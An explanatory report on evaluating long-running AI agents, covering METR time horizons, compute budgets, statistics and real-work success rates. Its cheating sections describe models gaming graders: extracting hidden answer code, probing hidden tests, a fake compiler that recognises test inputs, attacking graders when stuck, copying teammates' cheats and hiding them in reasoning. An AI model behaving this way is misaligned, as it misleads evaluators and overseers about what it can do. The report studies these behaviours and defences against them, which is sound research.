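METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

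Longer tasks address the lack of failures at the top of the scale, but their human times are harder to check. Paying several professionals to spend a month each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail or give up. METR could measure human times for only five of its 31 long tasks when "long" meant eight hours, so times for much longer tasks are likely to depend even more on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian's question about the shape of the difficulty curve also matters more, because an error in the shape would affect the models people most want to compare.

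The update also tested work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. The models failed the design task completely, but METR's staff design evaluations for a living and may have high standards. To tell how far behind people the models are, we would need to know how often a capable person with the same instructions produces a design the staff would use.

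Newsroom America reports that the gap probably comes from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and maths. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them.

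Results like these are hard to include in a time horizon. Fitting the curve requires a clear pass or fail for each run and a human completion time for each task, but judging an argument has no obvious end point. A model could have a horizon of several days on programs with good tests and still be unreliable on a judgement that takes a person 20 minutes. METR would have to report the two kinds of work separately, and people would have to score many of the judgement tasks by hand.

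## How does cheating distort the results?

METR's time horizon requires a clear pass or fail for every run, but an agent can pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader or the environment to get a high score without doing the intended task. For example, it might find the expected answers on the computer and copy them, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored results. When an estimate depends on a few long tasks, a few false passes can change it substantially.

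### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In other runs, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests.

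METR's estimate depends heavily on how it counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting them as successes would mean treating the ability to beat the grader as evidence that the model could have done the work, but finding a flaw in a test often takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure.

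Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly in three runs, cheats in five and fails in two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the tester excludes the runs with cheating. The tester can't tell from these counts whether the right figure is 30%, because the agent cheated only when it was hopelessly stuck, or 80%, because it could have solved the task honestly in all five runs but found cheating quicker.

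Excluding runs with cheating gives the right answer only if the agent would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, exclusion removes likely failures and makes the model look better than it is. It can also remove whole tasks. METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that show where the curve falls, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

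METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest is close to its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, below the result for Claude Mythos. METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. That judgment is reasonable, but this evidence is weaker than METR's own measurement would have been, especially because the scores came from the model's developer.

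All three figures also depend on METR's reviewers catching the cheating, because any cheat they miss counts as a success. Cheating isn't limited to one model. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

### Do longer runs lead to more cheating?

A longer run might give an agent more chances to find a weakness in the grader, put the agent under more pressure when honest progress stalls, and leave reviewers with more actions to check. All three explanations are plausible, but the evidence is uneven.

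*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a simple file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not a hidden set of tests that combined those features. The worst-case gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. More search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst-case gap often grew.

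Cheating can corrupt a best-so-far curve. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the fake because its visible score was higher, so the curve would have shown a large improvement.

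Such deliberate cheating was rare, though. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it came from features that worked on their own and failed when combined. That is poor engineering, and it misleads anyone who sees only the visible score, but it isn't evidence that agents look for loopholes. Program size is also only a rough guide to how long an agent works.

Evidence is mixed on how early agents start cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder that agents were not supposed to explore, then recorded every access. Half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of a run. However, the folder was easy to find, so this result is little guide to when agents would exploit weaknesses that take hours to discover. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues,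 2026), models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again.

Agents therefore have to explore to find some cheats. The idea that the risk of cheating keeps rising with each extra hour is still conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to give the same agents the same tasks with several time limits and count the cheats.

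There is better evidence that difficulty affects cheating. Agents cheated more on harder tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, and when Roth, Samanta and colleagues made individual games harder, most models cheated more. In one SWE-Marathon run, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided after about 25 steps that completing the project honestly was infeasible and began to attack the grader.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the effect of failure. They compared a model's internal activity on stories about tasks going well and tasks going badly, none of which mentioned cheating, and used the difference as a signal that a task is going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, the signal rose over the ten turns before a cheat but barely moved in runs without one. Weakening the signal cut cheating on one impossible task from 97% to 39%, and strengthening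 it raised cheating on another from 41% to 87%.

This is causal evidence, but only for one small model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failed runs whether or not the model cheated. Threats don't seem to have the same effect as failure, since telling models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference in the games. We therefore don't yet know whether stalled progress drives the leading models to cheat during runs of many hours.

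Longer runs give reviewers more to read, and automated reviewers miss some cheats. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark, TRACE, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheats. It seems likely that reviewers miss a larger share as runs get longer, but this is conjecture, and the TRACE figure doesn't show it.

### Cheating on SWE-Marathon

Desai and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating in the 1,300 runs on SWE-Marathon's 20 large projects. The model examined each run's log, submitted files and test output, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken some step towards a cheat, such as opening a solution file, and 13.8% of runs reached this level. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate cheat, and 132 runs (10.2%) scored that high.

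Agents tried to cheat at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks. Attempts were most common when the agent had to rebuild existing software, because there was a reference version to copy or imitate. An analysis of 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks found 81 cases of cheating, including 25 on the Java language server and 19 on the C compiler. Cheating attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as an honest run at the same task.

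Some models cheated far more often than others. GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The harness may also matter, since cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's analysed failures in the Terminus 2 harness but 24% in Codex.

None of the 132 cheats earned credit, so they didn't raise the published scores. If the graders had accepted them, GPT-5.5's pass rate would have risen by 26 percentage points, equal to the benchmark's best score. The scores may still understate what some agents could do, because an agent that cheats gets zero even if it could have finished without cheating.

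The perfect record applies only to cheats that the judge recognised. A cheat that fooled both the grader and the judge would appear in the results as an honest success. Desai and colleagues say they don't know how often this happened, and treat their rates as lower bounds.

A cheating rate also depends on which cheats a test makes possible. Roth and colleagues found that four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by breaking the rules, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated the least of the four on ImpossibleBench but the most when the researchers planted solutions in Terminal-Bench. SWE-Marathon's 13.8% rate is therefore not a general estimate of how often agents cheat.

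### When agents see one another's cheats

Large projects such as Cursor's browser use many agents that build on shared code, so one agent can copy another's cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a short programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually labelled each one accepted or rejected. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

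| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to dismiss as a difference between experiments. A rejected cheat still spread, perhaps because other agents saw that its method worked on the faulty test.

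Some agents cheated without an example, including 33% of those in new teams with an empty record in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate after three rounds to 12% instead of 30%.

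Cheating could carry over to a new problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A context reset may therefore limit the carryover, though Vaid tested it only on short problems.

Results for one model don't necessarily apply to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one type of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. On problems where its first attempt had failed, GPT-5.5 copied the cheat in 15% to 25% of cases after receiving feedback.

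Vaid's percentages shouldn't be applied directly to ordinary coding projects, where most tests are right and honest work can pass them. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work couldn't pass the faulty test. Each agent also had at most 20 tool calls, so the experiments show how cheating spreads between agents, not how it develops over a long run. They do show that a tester can't assume agents on a team will make independent mistakes.

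### Defences and the errors they leave

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a general warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. Explicitly forbidding access to solutions and tests cut the rate to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but testers can forbid only the shortcuts they think of.

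Hidden tests expose programs that fit only the visible ones, such as Codex's fake compiler. They are less useful for identifying cheating, because a genuine attempt with bugs can fail them too. They also cover a limited number of cases and stop being useful if an agent discovers them, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do. Adding more visible tests isn't a reliable alternative. In *SpecBench*, doing so cut the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 points but widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

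An isolated grader runs where the agent can't change it and receives only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then improved the graders by having one agent search for weaknesses and another repair them. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's results, with the cheating rates from runs in which the researchers told it to cheat:

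| | Original grader | Isolated grader | Isolated grader after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated successfully | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Cheated successfully when it could read the grader's code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Solved the task when working honestly | 90.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |

Isolation and repairs blocked most of the attacks without making it harder for honest work to pass. But the repaired graders still depended on secrecy, since the model beat them about half the time when it could read their code. The model also judged whether its own attacks counted as cheating, which makes the exact rates less certain.

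Isolation protects the grader, but a submission can still depend on something left on the agent's computer, so a tester can rebuild and run the final program in a clean environment. For a SWE-Marathon task that required a decompression program, the grader removed access to existing decompression software so that a submission couldn't use it to do the work. On the WebAssembly task, one agent wrote a checker that recognised the invalid files in the visible tests, but this failed because the grader rebuilt its tests from the official specification.

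Testing in a clean environment doesn't remove a cheat written into the program. The fake compiler would still pass the visible tests there, so a clean run also needs new inputs. A clean run can also fail a legitimate program, for example one that needs a package the agent installed but didn't list.

Transcripts can reveal cheats that leave no trace in the final program, such as reading a solution and rewriting it. The reviewer has to check what the agent did as well as how it explained itself, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the cheats by two small models came with reasoning that hid them or presented them as legitimate. Reviews can also produce false accusations. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were cheats, although a revised version was at least 99% accurate in the next six experiments.

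A second agent can review the code before the team accepts it. The reviewers in Hu and colleagues' study blocked most cheats, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the reviewers let more cheats through when they knew the code had passed the tests, so a tester should hide the test result from the reviewer. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a false pass doesn't become an example for the team. Rejected cheats may also need to be deleted from the shared record, but nobody has tested whether that stops other agents from copying them.

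## How should a test set time limits, costs and repeated runs?

A tester with a secure grader still has to decide how long each run may last, how much it may cost and how many times to repeat it. These choices can change which model ranks first.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. This invented table shows how many tasks each has solved after a given number of steps:

| Steps | Model A | Model B |
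|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 18 |
| 200 | 34 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 52 |

Model A wins by 12 tasks with a 50-step limit, but Model B wins by 17 with a 1,000-step limit. Someone who wants quick, cheap fixes should probably choose A. Neither score alone would show that A has almost stopped improving while B is still gaining. Longer runs don't always change the ranking, and the five models on *EdgeBench* kept the same order from hour two to hour twelve. A tester who measures at only one limit can't tell whether the ranking would change at another.

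In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) argues that a single score is fine if extra spending barely changes it. Otherwise, a tester could report the score at the point where more spending stops raising it, but some models' scores never level off. A tester could also report the cost of reaching a fixed score, such as 50 solved tasks, but this cost is undefined for a model that might not reach that score at any price.

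The cheapest way to plot score against budget is to let each agent run to the largest budget and record its score along the way, rather than do a separate set of runs for every limit. METR warns that the two methods give the same curve only if the agent would behave the same way under every limit. An agent that expects 1,000 steps might spend the first 50 reading the code, so its score at step 50 would understate what it could do with a real 50-step limit. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, though it says the size of this effect is unclear.

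### What larger budgets reveal

The broadest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task and limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens. The harness compacted long histories and let agents submit up to 999 answers.

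The table shows the average gain between the top of the usual budget range and the largest budget tested. The last column converts each gain to a common scale, the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
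| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little to gain on the two software benchmarks from token budgets larger than the usual ones. The SWE-Bench Pro results support this, since nearly doubling the tokens barely raised scores. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only a third. Relative to that increase, scores were rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. These rates are rough because the researchers had to estimate Terminal-Bench's usual budget from a time limit and used only 12 FrontierMath tasks.

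The curves also count a correct answer given at any point in a run, even if the agent later replaced it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. A user who can't recognise the correct answer would therefore gain less from a large budget than the curves suggest.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. The newer models didn't always use fewer tokens. A small fixed budget can therefore hide much of the difference between old and new models.

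The token budget can also distort the apparent speed of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking exercises was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so it doubled in about five eighths of the time.

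Small budgets have this effect because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would take. A tester could use this relationship as a first guess when setting larger limits for longer tasks. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, but that rise is steeper than its own fitted curve.

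### METR's expenditure horizon

A curve of score against spending also makes it possible to compare agents with people. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the spending level at which an agent and a person buy the same improvement. If $s_A(x)$ is the agent's score after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ is the person's, the horizon is the highest spending level at which the agent is still at least as good:

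$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Suppose a person needs $2,500 to make a program 1% faster. An agent makes it 1.3% faster for $2,000, then finds no further speedup. At that rate, the person would need $3,250 to match the agent, and this amount is the agent's horizon. The agent may be the better choice for budgets below it, but the person gets further with a larger budget.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. The test is hard because people have already found the easy improvements.

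To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 142 hours and together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other improvements, then raised the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 per 1% at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

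Six models then started from the contest's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 GPUs to test its ideas. The harness encouraged agents to continue because they often stopped early.

All six best-so-far curves rose, but some of the gains were noise in the timings. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small by comparison.

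Some of the real gains were also less useful than they looked. The contest's maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network just before the model reached the target, a trick that worked only for that exact target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

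The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row. The change from $120 to $3,300 shows that the measure can be unstable when an agent improves at about the same rate as a person, because a small change in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. The $14,400 figure is also well above the $10,000 budget, so it depends on an assumption about spending that METR didn't test.

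The $2,500 figure for human cost is probably too low. It leaves out research that contributors borrowed from published papers and the time they spent thinking about the contest in general, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. The harness may have shortened them, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs and METR thinks many were wasteful. But METR doubts that a cheaper harness would have led to larger speed-ups.

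METR also ran each model only once. Its error bands cover noise in the timings but not the chance that a second run would have found a different idea, so the gap between $3,300 and $2,300 is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better. The agents worked alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who use agents as assistants.

Models may also remember solutions from a public contest. When METR started earlier runs from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from later records. METR therefore moved the starting point to March 2026 and checked that none of the models could describe later records. METR still can't tell whether developers trained their models on the contest.

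The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the experiment left out some models already available, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results now look dated. METR reports in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that this model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the contest, though METR suspects that training may have targeted similar tasks. If agents eventually beat people at every spending level, the curves will no longer cross, so the horizon won't exist. METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score instead.

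### More tasks or more runs?

Many tests of long runs have about 20 tasks because each is expensive to build and run. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks once each and solves five. Its observed success rate $\hat p$ is 25%, but these 20 tasks are only a sample of the work the tester cares about. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

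$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 20$ tasks and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is 11% to 47%. It would be 17% to 35% if the agent solved 20 of 80 tasks, and 21% to 30% if it solved 80 of 320. Halving the width takes about four times as many tasks.

Running the same 20 tasks again helps much less, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. With $n$ tasks and $r$ runs of each, the standard error of the success rate $p$ is

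$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{r}\right)}$$

Here $\rho$ measures clustering, and a value of 1 means that runs of the same task always agree. Srinivasan and colleagues put it at 0.71 to 0.82 on software issues. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found mixed results for a third of the tasks. If GPT-5 succeeded in half of its runs on that third, METR's results imply a $\rho$ of about 2/3.

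With $\rho = 2/3$ and a true success rate of 25%, these designs give the following standard errors:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, once each | 20 | 9.7 |
| 20 tasks, 5 times each | 100 | 8.3 |
| 50 tasks, twice each | 100 | 5.6 |
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 4.3 |

Even unlimited repeats of the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 7.9 points, because only adding tasks can show whether the original set happened to be easy or hard.

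Repeated runs are still useful for other purposes, such as measuring reliability. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has the same average score as one that solves every task half the time, but a user can rely on the first for some jobs and has to check the second on all of them. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solved it, which rules out most lucky successes. Repeating a project is also the right way to test whether an agent can complete that particular project.

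Cost also matters. If a task costs $c_t$ to build and each run costs $c_r$, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

Suppose a task costs $5,000 to build, about what a tester would pay an expert for 40 hours of work at $125 an hour. If each run costs $100 and $\rho$ is 2/3, five runs per task is best. But if the tester uses the task for ten models, each model's share of the building cost is $500, and the best number falls to between one and two runs per model. METR's time-horizon tests use six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in total, and take one to two weeks of calendar time.

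A tester should compare two models on the same tasks, since only tasks that one model solves and the other fails can show which is better. Suppose one model solves five of 20 tasks, and the other solves the same five and four more. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model 12.5% of the time. There would have to be six differences, all favouring the same model, to bring this below 5%. Many gaps on 20-task leaderboards are therefore too small to show which model is better.

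### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also test whether models could help someone carry out a serious attack, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Stopping these runs too early can make a dangerous model look safe, which can do more harm than misranking two models.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns, using hypothetical figures, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

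A success on a small budget shows that a model has a capability, but a model that fails might still succeed with a larger budget. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser vulnerabilities, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Based on this and other tests, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. The score may be inflated, since in one case Astra used a different vulnerability it remembered instead of the intended one.

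Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on the same benchmark with a limit of 300 turns. In one set of runs, the model could stop at any time. In the other, the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped early without gaining full control of the program. The average number of attack stages completed, out of 16, was 11.80 in the first set and 12.61 in the second, so letting the model stop early slightly underestimated its ability. The comparison can't show how much the 300-turn limit lowered the score, if at all, because no run could exceed it.

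The two companies also combine attempts differently in their headline numbers. OpenAI gives a vulnerability full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, while Anthropic reports an average over individual attempts alongside a score based on three attempts. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The 67% figure may be more relevant for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

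Repeated failures are also weaker evidence of inability than they seem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would all fail 36% of the time. An attacker who could try 50 times would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers would like to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but AISI lists this as an open problem. In its hacking tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. That trend can't continue past 100%, and it can flatten earlier. A flat curve isn't always reassuring, because a model can level off at a high score, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the simulated attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off there, apparently because the task was too hard for it.

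AISI is instead trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the limit until a model stops solving new tasks. Until such budgets exist, if a model is still solving new tasks as the limit rises, a tester should describe its failures as inconclusive. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes rewriting developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets.

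### What can users and attackers afford?

Very large budgets can be misleading too. If an agent needs $50,000 to fix a bug that a person could fix for $500, its success has little practical importance. Ord argues that METR's time-horizon trend could mislead if costs are growing faster than horizons, because part of the progress would come from rising spending.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes two reasons costs rise. An agent may use more compute on the same task, or it may do a larger task that would also cost more if a person did it. Only the first makes agents less competitive. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen.

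This can be true even though people were the better investment above a few thousand dollars in the NanoGPT experiment. The NanoGPT contest is open-ended, its starting point was already highly optimised, and METR counted the cost of experiments. An agent can be cheap on tasks with a defined end point and still be a poor way to spend $10,000 on a program that experts have spent two years improving.

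The affordability argument is weaker for hacking. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many individual criminals could pay that, let alone a government. Testing is affordable too, since five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model at that average. Longer software projects cost far more. Opus 4.7's work on gotree cost $251, and 100 runs at that price would cost about $25,000.

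Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 | $200 | $40 |
| $10 | 40 | $800 | $20 |
| $50 | 50 | $3,000 | $60 |

The $2 limit stops most attempts before they can succeed. Under the $50 limit, many attempts keep spending money without ever succeeding. The $10 limit gives the most fixes for the money, but it is too low for a test of dangerous capability. Raising it to $50 yields ten more successes at only $220 each, and an attacker might be willing to pay that for one of them.

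McFadyen and colleagues note that the cheap end of a curve shows what people with few resources could do, while the expensive end shows what well-funded groups could do. No single budget can show both. If testers publish the whole curve in dollars, readers can find the budget that applies to them and look further along the curve as prices fall.

### What to disclose

A report on a long run should state:

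- the exact model, the harness and what happens when the context window fills up
- every limit on tokens, steps, time and money, and whether the agent knew about it
- how each run ended, and whether the harness told the agent to continue
- how many answers the agent could submit, what feedback it received and which answer counted
- the score at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest one
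- the number of tasks, the runs per task and an interval that reflects the small number of tasks
- the full cost, including experiments and failed runs
- the first and final results after fresh measurements, and how the score treats cheating

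## How reliable are long-running agents in real work?

A company that uses agents needs to know how often they finish the jobs its staff give them. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a grader, but a request at work may be vague, depend on other people or turn out to be impossible. People may also disagree about whether the agent did it well.

### OpenAI's internal success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

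| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than a reader might expect from METR's time horizons. In the spring, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

OpenAI explained its method in a September report. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

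Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can skew the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier labels 30 of the outcomes uncertain. If the agents succeeded on 32 of the other 70, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Agents often don't complete long tasks on their own. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this is consistent with the 35% success rate on much shorter tasks.

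A researcher may intervene to change the request or save time, even when the agent would have succeeded without help. If OpenAI counts every task with an intervention as a failure, its figures understate what the agents could have done alone.

Success also varied widely with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more (for technical questions and for building environments) from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

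| Type of work | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at watching a process or explaining something, and worst at building software that other systems depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

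Because of this spread, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks and writing code for running models made up the rest, agents would complete 36% of the tasks at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, they would complete 52%.

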